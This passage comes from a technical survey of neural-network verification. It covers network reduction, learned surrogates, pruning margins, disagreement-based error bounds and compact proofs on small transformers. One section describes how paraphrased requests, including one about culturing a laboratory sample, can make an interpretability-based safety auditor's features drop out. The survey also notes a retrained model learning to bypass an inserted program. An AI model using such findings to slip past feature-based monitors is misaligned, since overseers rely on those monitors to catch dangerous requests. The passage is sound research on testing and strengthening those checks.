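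Ladner and Althoff tested the method on 100 images of handwritten digits per network. On networks with two, four or six layers of 256 neurons, the method kept only 5 to 15% of the neurons on average, and the verifier could still prove robustness for every image when each pixel changed by up to 0.01. An earlier method that grouped similar neurons had to keep 80 to 90% of them to guarantee the result.

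They also varied the tolerance, which is half the widest range a removed neuron may have. The table shows the results for two digit classifiers with six layers of 200 neurons, one with ReLUs and one with sigmoids (smooth activations that level off at 0 and 1). Every pixel could change by up to 0.005. The "proofs kept" columns compare the reduced network with the original.

| Tolerance | Sigmoid neurons left | Sigmoid proofs kept | ReLU neurons left | ReLU proofs kept |
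|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

On the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance gives a smaller network, but if the tolerance is too large, some proofs fail. On the ReLU network, the tolerance hardly affects the size, because most of the removed neurons are off for the whole input class and would be removed at any tolerance. The high reduction rates for ReLU networks are less useful than they look, because removing these neurons makes each bound faster to compute but doesn't reduce the number of cases to check.

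Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so the method can also group similar pixel values before the first layer. One digit classifier was tested with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. Grouping reduced its 784 inputs to 28 on average and cut the time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. On larger colour-image networks from an earlier competition, about 10% of the neurons remained.

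The aircraft collision-avoidance networks were harder to shrink, probably because their input classes are much broader. In one example, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time to reduce the network. Ladner and Althoff note that a rival method could shrink these networks to ten neurons in total. However, the resulting output ranges were up to 10^17 wide in each direction, which was too wide to prove anything.

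### A smaller network that never outputs less

A smaller network can be used to prove y ≤ 2.5 if its output is at least as large as the original's on every input and never exceeds 2.5. The two outputs don't have to be close on every input. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) build such a network in *Abstraction and Refinement* and add detail only where the proof fails.

They first rewrite the original so that each hidden neuron affects the output in one direction. A neuron that raises the output through some connections and lowers it through others becomes two copies, one for each group of connections. This at most doubles the network. They then shrink it with two operations:

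- Freezing replaces a neuron by a constant, which is its upper limit if the neuron raises the output and its lower limit if it lowers the output.
- Merging replaces two neurons that raise the output by one. Each incoming weight, and the bias, is the larger of the two originals, and each outgoing weight is their sum. For neurons that lower the output, the smaller weights and bias replace the larger ones.

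Suppose a and b lie between 0 and 1, and the output is ReLU(a + 2b) + ReLU(2a + b). Merging the two neurons gives 2·ReLU(2a + 2b), which is never smaller than the original output. The merged network's maximum is 8, while the original's is 6.

Liu and colleagues state the merging rule for all inputs, but it can fail when an incoming value is negative. In the example network, merging gives 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is 0 at (1, −1), where the original output y is 2. This failure cannot occur in later layers because they receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative. In the first layer, the user can shift the inputs so that they start at zero. For the example, this makes the merged network valid, but the resulting bound is only y ≤ 8. Pixel values are usually non-negative, but scaled flight measurements can be negative, so results on the collision-avoidance networks are reliable only if the software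 handles negative inputs.

After shrinking the network, the method passes it to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier proves the claim, the original network satisfies it too. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method runs the original on that input. If the original also violates the claim, the claim is false. Otherwise, the method undoes the freezing or merging steps that caused the most error at that input until the shrunken network no longer violates the claim there. The order in which it applied the steps limits the order in which it can undo them, because the wrong order could leave a network that sometimes outputs less than the original. In the worst case the method restores the whole network, so it is complete if the verifier is.

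The example network shows this worst case. Freezing h1 at 2 gives 2 + h2, which equals 4 at (1, −1). The true output there is 2, so the alarm is false. Undoing the only step restores the original network, so the attempt has saved nothing.

The method did save time on harder problems. Liu and colleagues ran Marabou with and without the reduction on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons. They used 25 images for each size of change and a limit of ten hours per image.

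| Largest pixel change | Marabou alone | Solved | With reduction | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 seconds | 25 | 100 seconds | 25 |
| 0.03 | 7,085 seconds | 22 | 972 seconds | 25 |
| 0.04 | 17,063 seconds | 15 | 2,458 seconds | 25 |
| 0.05 | 28,465 seconds | 7 | 8,057 seconds | 20 |

The times are averages. At 0.02 the problems were easy enough that building the smaller network took more time than it saved. At 0.03 the time fell by 86%. With another verifier, Planet, the reduction cut the time by 54% to 78% at all four sizes. On a colour-image classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, at a pixel change of 0.003, Marabou solved none of 12 problems without the reduction and seven with it.

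The networks didn't always shrink much. The reduced collision-avoidance networks that led to a proof had 210 to 271 hidden neurons on average, down from 300. An older tool based on the same idea produced networks with 684 to 887, more than twice the original size, because its preparation step could quadruple the number of neurons.

### Pruning and the 2τ rule

Developers often prune networks, deleting weights or neurons that seem to matter little, to make the networks run faster on small devices. A proof that the pruned network is robust doesn't automatically apply to the original, but it does if the pruned network's lead is large enough.

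Let f_i be the original network's score for label i, and g_i the pruned network's score. Suppose every pair of scores differs by at most τ on the whole input class. Let c be the label that should win and j any other label. The original's score for c is at least g_c − τ, and its score for j is at most g_j + τ. Therefore

f_c − f_j ≥ (g_c − τ) − (g_j + τ) = (g_c − g_j) − 2τ.

If the pruned network's margin g_c − g_j exceeds 2τ for every rival j and every input in the class, the original network must choose c on all of those inputs. With τ = 0.2, a pruned margin of 0.5 is enough because it exceeds 0.4. With τ = 0.3, the margin would have to exceed 0.6, so 0.5 is too small to prove robustness, although the original may still be robust. The argument depends only on τ, so it also applies to rounded weights or to a weight matrix replaced by one of lower rank.

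The factor of 2 is there because the error might lower the winning score and raise a rival's at the same input. If a verifier bounds the change in the margin directly, the bound may be smaller than 2τ because the two errors may partly cancel. When the output is a single score compared with a fixed threshold, an allowance of τ is enough.

The rule can also fail when the original network is robust. Pruning can reduce the original's margin by up to 2τ, and the remaining margin must still exceed 2τ. The rule is therefore certain to succeed only when the original's margin is above 4τ. It is most likely to fail on images close to a decision boundary, which are often already the hardest to verify.

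Finding a useful τ for a deep network is difficult. Suppose pruning changes every neuron in the first layer by at most 0.01, and the absolute weights into each later neuron add up to 10. A simple layer-by-layer bound on the change then grows tenfold with each layer, reaching 10 after three more layers. Pruning also may not make verification easier, because deleting individual weights leaves every ReLU in place. Only removing a neuron or making it stable reduces the number of possible splits.

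### When the comparison is easier than the question

The main difficulty with order reduction is that bounding its error requires analysing the original network over the same inputs. In the extreme case where the reduced network g always returns 0, verifying g is trivial, but bounding f − g means bounding the original network f. A general method for comparing networks must therefore be at least as powerful as a general verifier.

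Even a good reduction can be hard to justify. The function x1 + 1 has no neurons, and on the square it is never below y and never above 2, so it would immediately prove y ≤ 2.5. But this first requires a proof that y ≤ x1 + 1 at every point of the square. With triangle relaxations and neuron splits, that proof has to cover all four activation patterns, whereas proving y ≤ 2.5 directly took only three cases. Because y − x1 − 1 is convex, the corner check can justify the reduction in four runs, but the same four runs also prove y ≤ 2.5 without the reduction.

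Freezing and merging need no separate comparison because each step is sound by construction, but the resulting bounds are looser, as with y ≤ 4 and y ≤ 8. Analysing a combined network can measure the difference more accurately, but that network contains all the neurons of both the original and the reduced network.

The comparison is easy when the two networks are nearly the same. Suppose the example had a third neuron with an output between 0 and 2 and an output weight of 0.01. Removing it changes the total by at most 0.02, whatever the rest of the network does. If the verifier proves y ≤ 2 for the remaining two neurons, the full output is at most 2.02. The method of bounding differences directly, described earlier for two copies of one network, also works well here because most of the calculation is common to both networks and cancels.

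Reduction can also save time when many questions share one comparison. If the comparison takes 100 seconds, and each question takes 7 seconds on the original network but 4 on the reduced one, the total time is lower from the 34th question onwards. Ladner and Althoff point out that a network reduced for one input class remains valid for every smaller class inside it, so a verifier that splits the inputs can reuse it for each part. They also tried this on a simulated drone settling at a fixed height, reducing its controller for a slightly enlarged set of states. They could reuse the reduced controller in 60% of the remaining time steps, and the verifier went back to the original network in the others.

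Reduction doesn't seem to have become a standard part of the fastest verifiers. Vibecheck's developers don't list it among the techniques in their 2026 tool. Liu and colleagues measured their savings on Marabou and Planet, and left combining the method with fast bound propagation to future work. GPU verifiers can now solve the whole collision-avoidance benchmark. They still fail on large networks when many neurons are unstable and strongly affect the output, and removing those neurons would add the most error.

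## Using a learned surrogate in place of the network

Building a surrogate requires only the network's outputs, whereas order reduction requires its weights. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the outputs and train a simpler model to reproduce them. Because the model learns from these outputs rather than the correct answers, a good surrogate also copies the network's mistakes. When the surrogate is another neural network, researchers call this distillation.

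Engineers have long used surrogates in place of slow physical simulations. *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (Li, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) applied the idea to families of networks that share a design but start from different random weights. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the trained networks' predictions. A Gaussian process is a statistical model defined mainly by a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. The fitted formula shows, for example, how quickly the networks' outputs tend to vary as the input changes. They used such surrogates to predict which designs would do well on new data.

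A surrogate can be accurate on average and still be useless for a proof. In one demonstration, the surrogate followed the general rise and fall of some ReLU networks but missed the sharp corner in the middle, because the chosen formula only produces smooth curves. This error hardly affects the average, but a worst-case claim could fail at the corner.

Testing the surrogate on more inputs doesn't solve the problem. If the network has the very narrow spike described earlier and the surrogate doesn't, the two would probably agree on every random test, even though y ≤ 2.5 holds only for the surrogate. A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, but this wouldn't reveal the spike either, because once the correlation formula is fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the samples lie and not on the outputs there.

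### One-sided and two-sided error

A least-squares linear fit to the example network, using points spread evenly over the square, gives x1 + 2/3. Its typical error is about 0.24, but it is 1/3 too low along the edges of the square and 2/3 too high at the centre. Raising it by 1/3 gives g = x1 + 1. As explained earlier, g is never below y and never above 2, which proves that y ≤ 2.5.

That proof relies on the direction of the error. The exact gap is

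g − y = 1 − max(|x1|, |x2|),

which is 0 along the edges and 1 at the centre. Someone who knew only that g and y differ by at most 1 would have to allow for y being 1 above g. The best conclusion would then be y ≤ 3, which is too weak.

The corner check proves in four runs that y never exceeds g, but it can't establish the two-sided bound because it doesn't limit how far g rises above y. The two functions are equal at every corner, even though they aren't identical.

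A two-sided bound works better with a surrogate placed midway between the extremes. The function x1 + 1/2 is always within 1/2 of y and never exceeds 1.5, so y ≤ 2. Proving an upper limit on y requires only one side of that bound, that y never exceeds x1 + 1/2 by more than 1/2, which is again the inequality y ≤ x1 + 1. Proving a lower limit requires the other side, that the surrogate never exceeds y by more than a known amount.

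### Agreement on labels

Classifiers can also be compared by either their scores or their labels. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies both. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the class, and Top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same label. For example, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are very close to scores of 0.49 and 0.51 but give a different label, while scores of 9 and 1 are much further away but give the same label.

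Checking either kind of equivalence is coNP-complete, as is verifying a single network. Top-1 equivalence is also usually false over a large input class, because even a small change to a network moves its decision boundaries slightly. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, which requires the labels to match only where one network, chosen as the reference, has a confidence (the softmax probability of its top label) of at least δ.

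This condition can be combined with the 2τ rule for pruned networks. A confidence of δ means that the top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 1.1 when δ is 75%. If no score differs between the two networks by more than 0.5, a lead above 1 guarantees the same label, so the networks agree wherever the reference is at least 75% confident. If the surrogate is the reference, the real network gives the same label as the surrogate on those inputs.

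Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a tool that bounds the difference between two networks layer by layer. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, its median speed was more than 300 times that of α,β-CROWN. However, this approach works best when the two networks have similar weights, and a surrogate trained from scratch usually has quite different weights from the original network.

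What a proof about the surrogate implies for the network depends on which kind of bound is available:

| What is known about surrogate and network | What carries over to the network |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is never lower | Upper limits on the output |
| Outputs differ by at most τ | Upper and lower limits, loosened by τ, and labels where the surrogate's lead exceeds 2τ |
| Labels always match | Any claim about labels, including robustness |
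| Labels differ on at most a share p of inputs from a distribution | The error rate on that distribution, to within p |

### Bounding the error rate through disagreement

The weakest bound in the table is also the easiest to obtain. If the surrogate labels an input correctly and the network gives the same label, the network is right too. Whenever the network is wrong, then, either the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. It follows that

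network's error rate ≤ surrogate's error rate + rate of disagreement,

where all three rates refer to the same distribution of inputs. If the surrogate is wrong on 3% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 2%, the network is wrong on at most 5%. Measuring disagreement requires no correct labels, since one only has to run both models and compare.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this inequality to certify networks that are hard to certify directly. Many existing bounds on a large network's error rate are vacuous, and others apply only to a modified version of the network. Bazinet et al. certify a surrogate and add a bound on its disagreement with the real network. Their three theorems cover different measures of error. In each, f is the network, h is the surrogate, m is the number of fresh inputs and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

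- **Error rate.** R(f) ≤ R(h) + B(k, m, δ), where k is the number of unlabelled inputs on which the labels differ. B is the largest disagreement rate at which k or fewer disagreements would still occur with probability at least δ. With no disagreements on 10,000 inputs, B is 0.046% for δ = 1%.
- **Smooth losses.** L(f) ≤ L(h) + 2K·kl⁻¹(d/2, ln(1/δ)/m). Here d is the average, over unlabelled inputs, of the total absolute difference between the two models' label probabilities. K limits how fast the loss L can change with those probabilities.
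- **Other bounded losses.** L(f) ≤ L(h) + λ·kl⁻¹(e/λ, ln(1/δ)/m). Here e is the average absolute difference between the two models' losses, which requires labelled inputs, and λ is the width of the loss's range.

The function kl⁻¹(q, c) is the largest p for which q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is at most c. In practice it is the measured average q plus a margin that shrinks as m grows. The last two theorems also allow a surrogate with random weights, in which case L(h), d and e are averages over the weights.

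The surrogate needs a bound of its own, which fails with some small probability too. Bazinet and colleagues tried several ways to get one:

- They trained a surrogate on a random subset of the training data. The surrogate never saw the remaining examples, so these serve as an ordinary test set for it.
- They trained on a subset selected by an algorithm such as Pick-To-Learn. A model that depends on only a few examples has limited room to overfit, but the bound has to account for how many subsets the algorithm could have selected.
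- They trained a network on part of the data, then adjusted it with an update compressed to about 30 or 40 bytes. So few bytes can describe only a limited number of models, which again limits overfitting.
- They gave the surrogate random weights. The bound, from a theory called PAC-Bayes, gets looser as training moves the distribution of weights away from where it started.

The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the real network's error rate, with 99% confidence. MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

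| How the surrogate was obtained | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed update | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Random weights | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Best other selected subset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| *Network's measured test error* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

Two earlier methods that apply to an unmodified network did far worse. One gave error bounds of 86.55% and 90.58%, close to the error rate of guessing at random among ten classes. The other gave bounds of more than 100 million per cent.

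Most of the new bounds are useful, but they are well above the measured error, especially on CIFAR-10. One reason is that a weak surrogate raises the bound twice, through its own error and through its disagreement with the network. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 14.95%, about 9 points worse than the network, so the two must disagree on at least 9% of images. Adding this to the surrogate's own error gives about 24%, and more data could not bring the bound below that.

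The method also makes sense only when labels are scarce. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues set aside 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If those images had labels, testing the network on them directly would give an upper bound of about 6.5%, much better than 17.36%. The theorem for other bounded losses requires labelled images that the network hasn't trained on, so it seems useful mainly when there are too few of them for a direct test. The theorem for error rates is easier to justify because it works with unlabelled data, which is usually much cheaper to collect.

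Tight bounds were harder to get for larger models. Bazinet and colleagues trained DistilBERT and GPT-2 to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. They then trained compressed surrogates partly on the networks' answers to about 2.8 million reviews, which they treated as unlabelled. They measured error with the Huber loss, which can't exceed 0.18 here. For DistilBERT, the measured loss was 0.012 and the bound was 0.059. For GPT-2, the measured loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, which is valid but not very informative because it is close to the maximum.

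Disagreement between two models can also be useful when neither has a bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of both language models to 4 bits and showed that, with suitable settings, the error rate changed by at most about 2 percentage points. A developer who has already tested the original model can use this result to justify using the smaller version.

Like other average-case guarantees, these bounds don't protect any particular input. A network could satisfy a 2% bound and still fail on every image that contains a rare trigger.

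### Replacement networks inside language models

Researchers who try to explain language models often study a surrogate for one layer at a time. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector of numbers that a layer passes on, converts it into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original vector from the few that are active. If H is the vector, the autoencoder computes

W_dec·φ(W_enc·H + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ H,

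where φ is an activation function such as ReLU. For GPT-2, H has 768 numbers and the autoencoder has 24,576 features. A transcoder has the same form, but it reproduces the output of one of the model's feedforward blocks from that block's input. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

In their 2026 work on GPT-2 and other language models, Ladner and Althoff call both kinds interpretable replacement networks. A safety auditor might read the labels of the active features and block a request if they suggested something dangerous. This works only if the replacement network matches the model closely, including on inputs chosen to mislead the auditor.

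To test this, they replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, replaced all the main words before a target word, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the model's internal values for each version and found the smallest box containing them. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those of the original sentence. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means identical lists. The table shows results for the worst layer of some of the models.

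| Model and replacement network | One synonym | Several synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means the two lists of 20 features share eight or nine, and 0.05 means they share about two. GPT-2's autoencoder was the least stable of the nine replacement networks in the study, so its figures shouldn't be taken as typical. The figures also overstate the effect of a paraphrase alone, because the worst point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. In one example, Ladner and Althoff changed "someone" to "somebody" in a request about culturing a laboratory sample. Their search found internal values at which all four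 biological features dropped out of the top eight, but the reworded sentence doesn't necessarily produce those values.

A replacement network with stable features can still be untrustworthy. If it displayed the same harmless features for every input, it would have a perfect overlap of 1 but provide no information about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the error. An autoencoder passes their test at level δ if, for every H in the box, every number in the reconstruction is within δ of the corresponding number in H. For a transcoder, the comparison is with the output of the block it replaces. They prove this two-sided bound by verifying a combined network that subtracts one output from the other, as Xiang and Shao did for controllers.

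Verification is practical despite the many features because they all sit in a single layer between two linear steps. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every feature's incoming sum over a box of inputs, and the verifier can then reduce the whole layer to one small matrix plus an error term. A typical proof for one sentence and one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The autoencoder's certified error was below 1 for GPT-2's first layers but grew in later layers. Gradient search found real errors that grew in the same way, so loose bounds do not explain all of the growth.

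Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This cut the median certified error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which makes the explanations shorter. However, reconstruction of unaltered sentences got slightly worse.

Whether retraining reduced the certified error depended on the size of the box. With fixed-size boxes instead of ones drawn around paraphrases, retraining cut the median certified error from 320 to 95 when every number could move by 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when every number could move by only 0.01. The certified errors were large even after retraining. In the paraphrase boxes, the numbers typically moved by up to about 0.7, but the median bound on the reconstruction error was about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences the bound was above 870.

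Even after the autoencoder was retrained, only two or three of the original top 20 features were guaranteed to stay active. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value in the box. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, because swapping in a single synonym changed its next token about a fifth of the time. If the model's own computation changes, a faithful replacement network should show different features. The experiment can't fully separate GPT-2's contribution from the autoencoder's.

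A small δ would not establish what the features mean, either. Ladner and Althoff cite earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features. Two autoencoders could therefore both reconstruct H accurately but give an auditor different explanations. An autoencoder might also lack a feature for some dangerous concept, and the auditor would then miss it. Each proof also covers only one layer, so it doesn't limit how much later layers might amplify an error.

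### Deploying the surrogate instead

If a surrogate does the job well enough, a developer can deploy it in place of the original network and avoid having to prove that the two agree. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* compares this option with the usual one of leaving the model unchanged.

If the model stays as it is, proving that a short program describes its decisions on a declared set of prompts takes two steps. The first is to show that a surrogate makes the same decision as the relevant part of the model on every prompt in the set. The second is to show that the program makes the same decision as the surrogate on every prompt in the set. The first step requires a complete table of the model's answers, so this method only works for sets small enough to enumerate.

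The alternative is to replace one of the model's attention heads with the program and retrain the rest of the model to work with it. Matching behaviour turned out to be poor evidence that the model was using the program. In one test with a model of about 8,000 parameters, retraining restored the original behaviour almost perfectly, but the model had learned to bypass the program. The eventual solution was to train only the parameters that have no effect when the program is removed and freeze the rest, so that training can't create a new way to bypass it.

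This method produced the GPT-2-scale proof about closing quotation marks mentioned earlier, which covers 1,280 prompts. The proof also showed that the model's choice of a single or double mark stays the same when every number in its final internal vector changes by up to 0.01. Running the prompts could have checked the choices themselves, but the claim about small changes covers infinitely many vectors, so it needed a proof. Preparing the model for verification raised its loss on ordinary web text from 3.134 to 3.206. The method worked less well for matching brackets, where no circuit gave exact results until it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

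## Shorter proofs from knowing how the network works

An explanation of a network can look convincing and still be wrong, as the sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 showed. Gross and colleagues proposed a strict test in 2024. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour on all inputs with less computation than running the network on every input. They call this a compact proof.

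A compact proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. An explanation of how the network works guides the design of the program, but the argument doesn't depend on that explanation being true. If the explanation is wrong, the number will be low, but the guarantee will still hold.

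### How the network finds the largest number

The test case is the toy task mentioned earlier, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network is a transformer with a single attention head, no feedforward layers and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

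The weights show that the head attends most to the largest token and copies it to the output. Raising a token by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Copying a token raises that token's output score by about 22 relative to the others. The last token in the sequence also affects the output through a path that bypasses attention, but this effect is much smaller.

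These averages suggest that the hardest sequences have several tokens just below the largest. For 45, 44, 44, 44, the largest token gets only about 53% of the attention, because the three 44s get the rest. The score for 45 leads the score for 44 by about (0.53 − 0.47) × 22, or roughly 1.5. The direct path typically contributes about 2.5 in either direction, so it could reverse the answer. If the 44s were 43s instead, the lead would be about 13.

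### Three different tokens are enough

Running the network on every sequence takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. The first compact proof avoids most of this work by showing that the network's answers on simple sequences determine its answers on more complicated ones.

Take the sequence 5, 40, 12, 30, where the right answer is 40, and pick any wrong answer w. For each token t, let a_t be its attention score and v_t the amount by which copying t favours w over 40. Let d be the amount by which the direct path favours w. Ignoring the small effect of token positions, w beats 40 only if

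Σ v_t·exp(a_t) / Σ exp(a_t) + d > 0.

The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change the sign:

Σ (v_t + d)·exp(a_t) > 0.

Each token now adds a separate term to the sum. If the term for 5 is larger than the term for 12, replacing 12 with a second 5 raises the sum. Otherwise, replacing 5 with a second 12 raises it or leaves it the same. So if w loses on both (5, 40, 5, 30) and (12, 40, 12, 30), it also loses on the original sequence. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. These sequences play the same role as the corners of the square in the earlier convexity argument.

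There are about 87,000 ways to choose the three tokens, with a few cases for each. Suppose the largest token is 40, the last is 30, and the check succeeds for 38 of the 40 smaller tokens. The proof then covers 38 × 38 = 1,444 of the 1,600 ways to fill two free positions with smaller tokens. The program allows for positions by assuming the worst possible order of the tokens.

The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than enumeration, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. The missing 4.6 percentage points come mostly from sequences that the network gets right but the proof can't cover.

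Enumeration is still feasible for four tokens, so Gross and colleagues could compare the two methods. For sequences of 20 tokens, enumeration would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large 2020 language model. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Cutting the proof again

Checking triples of tokens takes a lot of computation with a realistic vocabulary, since GPT-2's 50,257 tokens form more than 10^14 triples. Gross and colleagues therefore designed 100 "subcubic" proofs, which consider at most pairs of tokens and assume the worst about anything they leave out. For example, the program finds the direct path's largest harmful effect over all last tokens and uses that value every time, instead of adding the effect for each last token.

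The worst cases of two terms may not occur together, so bounding them separately can give a much weaker bound than necessary. Suppose one term is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, while another is between 9 and 11 in case A and between −1 and 1 in case B. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of only −1. Moving the second term's average in each case (10 in A, 0 in B) into the first term makes the first term 10 in both cases. What remains of the second term is never below −1, so the bound becomes 9. This change alone raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

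A further shortcut uses the structure of the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 table with one entry for each pair of last token and attended token. The scores depend almost entirely on the attended token, so the rows are nearly identical and 64 numbers come close to describing the whole table. The table is close to one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and that part is about 600 times as large as the next component. The program can use this low-rank approximation and put a worst-case limit on the remainder.

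The quality of that limit matters a great deal. Adding the same amount to every score in a row changes nothing, so only differences within a row count. If the remainder is a product of matrices A and B, two entries in row i of the product differ by at most

Σ |A_il| × (largest difference within row l of B),

summed over l. The program can compute this without multiplying the matrices. A cruder limit, based only on the remainder's overall size, can make the proof useless. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

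| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without moving averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention scores, crude error limit | 2^22 | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, crude error limit | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

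The low-rank versions reduce the work for one part of the network but don't shorten the whole proof for a network of this size. Checking that the head copies tokens correctly still requires multiplying out a full table, and Gross and colleagues found no way to do it with less computation.

The results support the idea that proofs can be used to measure understanding of a network. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention table was closer to the low-rank description. But shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, because every simplification loses some detail.

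### Small errors that compound

The attention table is a product of several weight matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to save more work by simplifying each matrix separately before multiplying. The actual error in the table stayed small, but the worst-case limit on that error was orders of magnitude larger, and the bound on accuracy became trivial.

For example, suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof that can't rule out all the errors having the same sign has to allow for a total of 10. Now suppose the next layer adds up 1,000 such totals, with weights of +0.03 or −0.03. The typical error is still about 0.3, but the worst case is 300. A network whose correct answer leads by 5 would almost always be right, but the proof would fail after one layer.

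To do better, a proof must show why the errors can't all line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand. The leftover parts of the weights may look like noise, with no pattern for a proof to use. This is a more serious obstacle than network size alone, because unexplained errors have more chances to grow in deeper networks.

### Networks that do arithmetic

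The network for finding the largest number has no ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a small transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. This transformer adds numbers modulo 59, where totals wrap around to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

The network represents a number a as an angle k·a, using a few different values of k. Averaging the two inputs produces the angle k(a + b)/2, which the ReLU layer then has to double. Earlier researchers had shown that it does so by running every input, but not how. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

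∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. Its input weights determine the angle φ at which it samples the curve, and its weights as a whole determine the rectangle's width.

This explanation gives an error bound that is quick to compute. Once a linear part of the calculation is separated out, the remaining curve never has a slope steeper than 2. Within each rectangle, the error is therefore at most twice the distance from the sampled angle. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons, and the total holds for every a, b and c. For the network studied most closely, the bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on k. Anything below 100% is non-vacuous, but the true error was only 3% to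 5%. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles cancelling out.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and found the pattern in most of them. Their bound covers this approximation within one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network. Running the network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs would also be easy, so the result matters mainly because it shows that an explanation can replace enumeration for a ReLU layer.

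Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that accounts for both teams' findings.

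Their proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so its correct answer leads by the same amount on every pair, and one run is enough to measure that lead. For each pair, the program then bounds the difference between the real and idealised networks. It counts the pair as correct if the lead exceeds that bound, as with the 2τ rule for pruned networks.

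The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but close to 0% for about half. Many of the failures were networks that didn't fit the explanation, such as some that lacked neurons it requires. Among the 55 networks without a known mismatch, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% every time.

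A strong bound is good evidence that an explanation is right, but a failed proof doesn't show that it is false, since the proof may have used needlessly loose bounds. Researchers more often test explanations by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues ran such tests on a network that the earlier explanation could not describe, and the results still seemed to support it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to explaining networks and consider compact proofs promising, although Jaburi had also worked on the proofs for these networks.

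### Proofs from automatically learned features

All these proofs required people to study a particular kind of network and write an argument for it, which isn't practical for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method that starts from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but uses one list of features to reconstruct the internal values at many layers.

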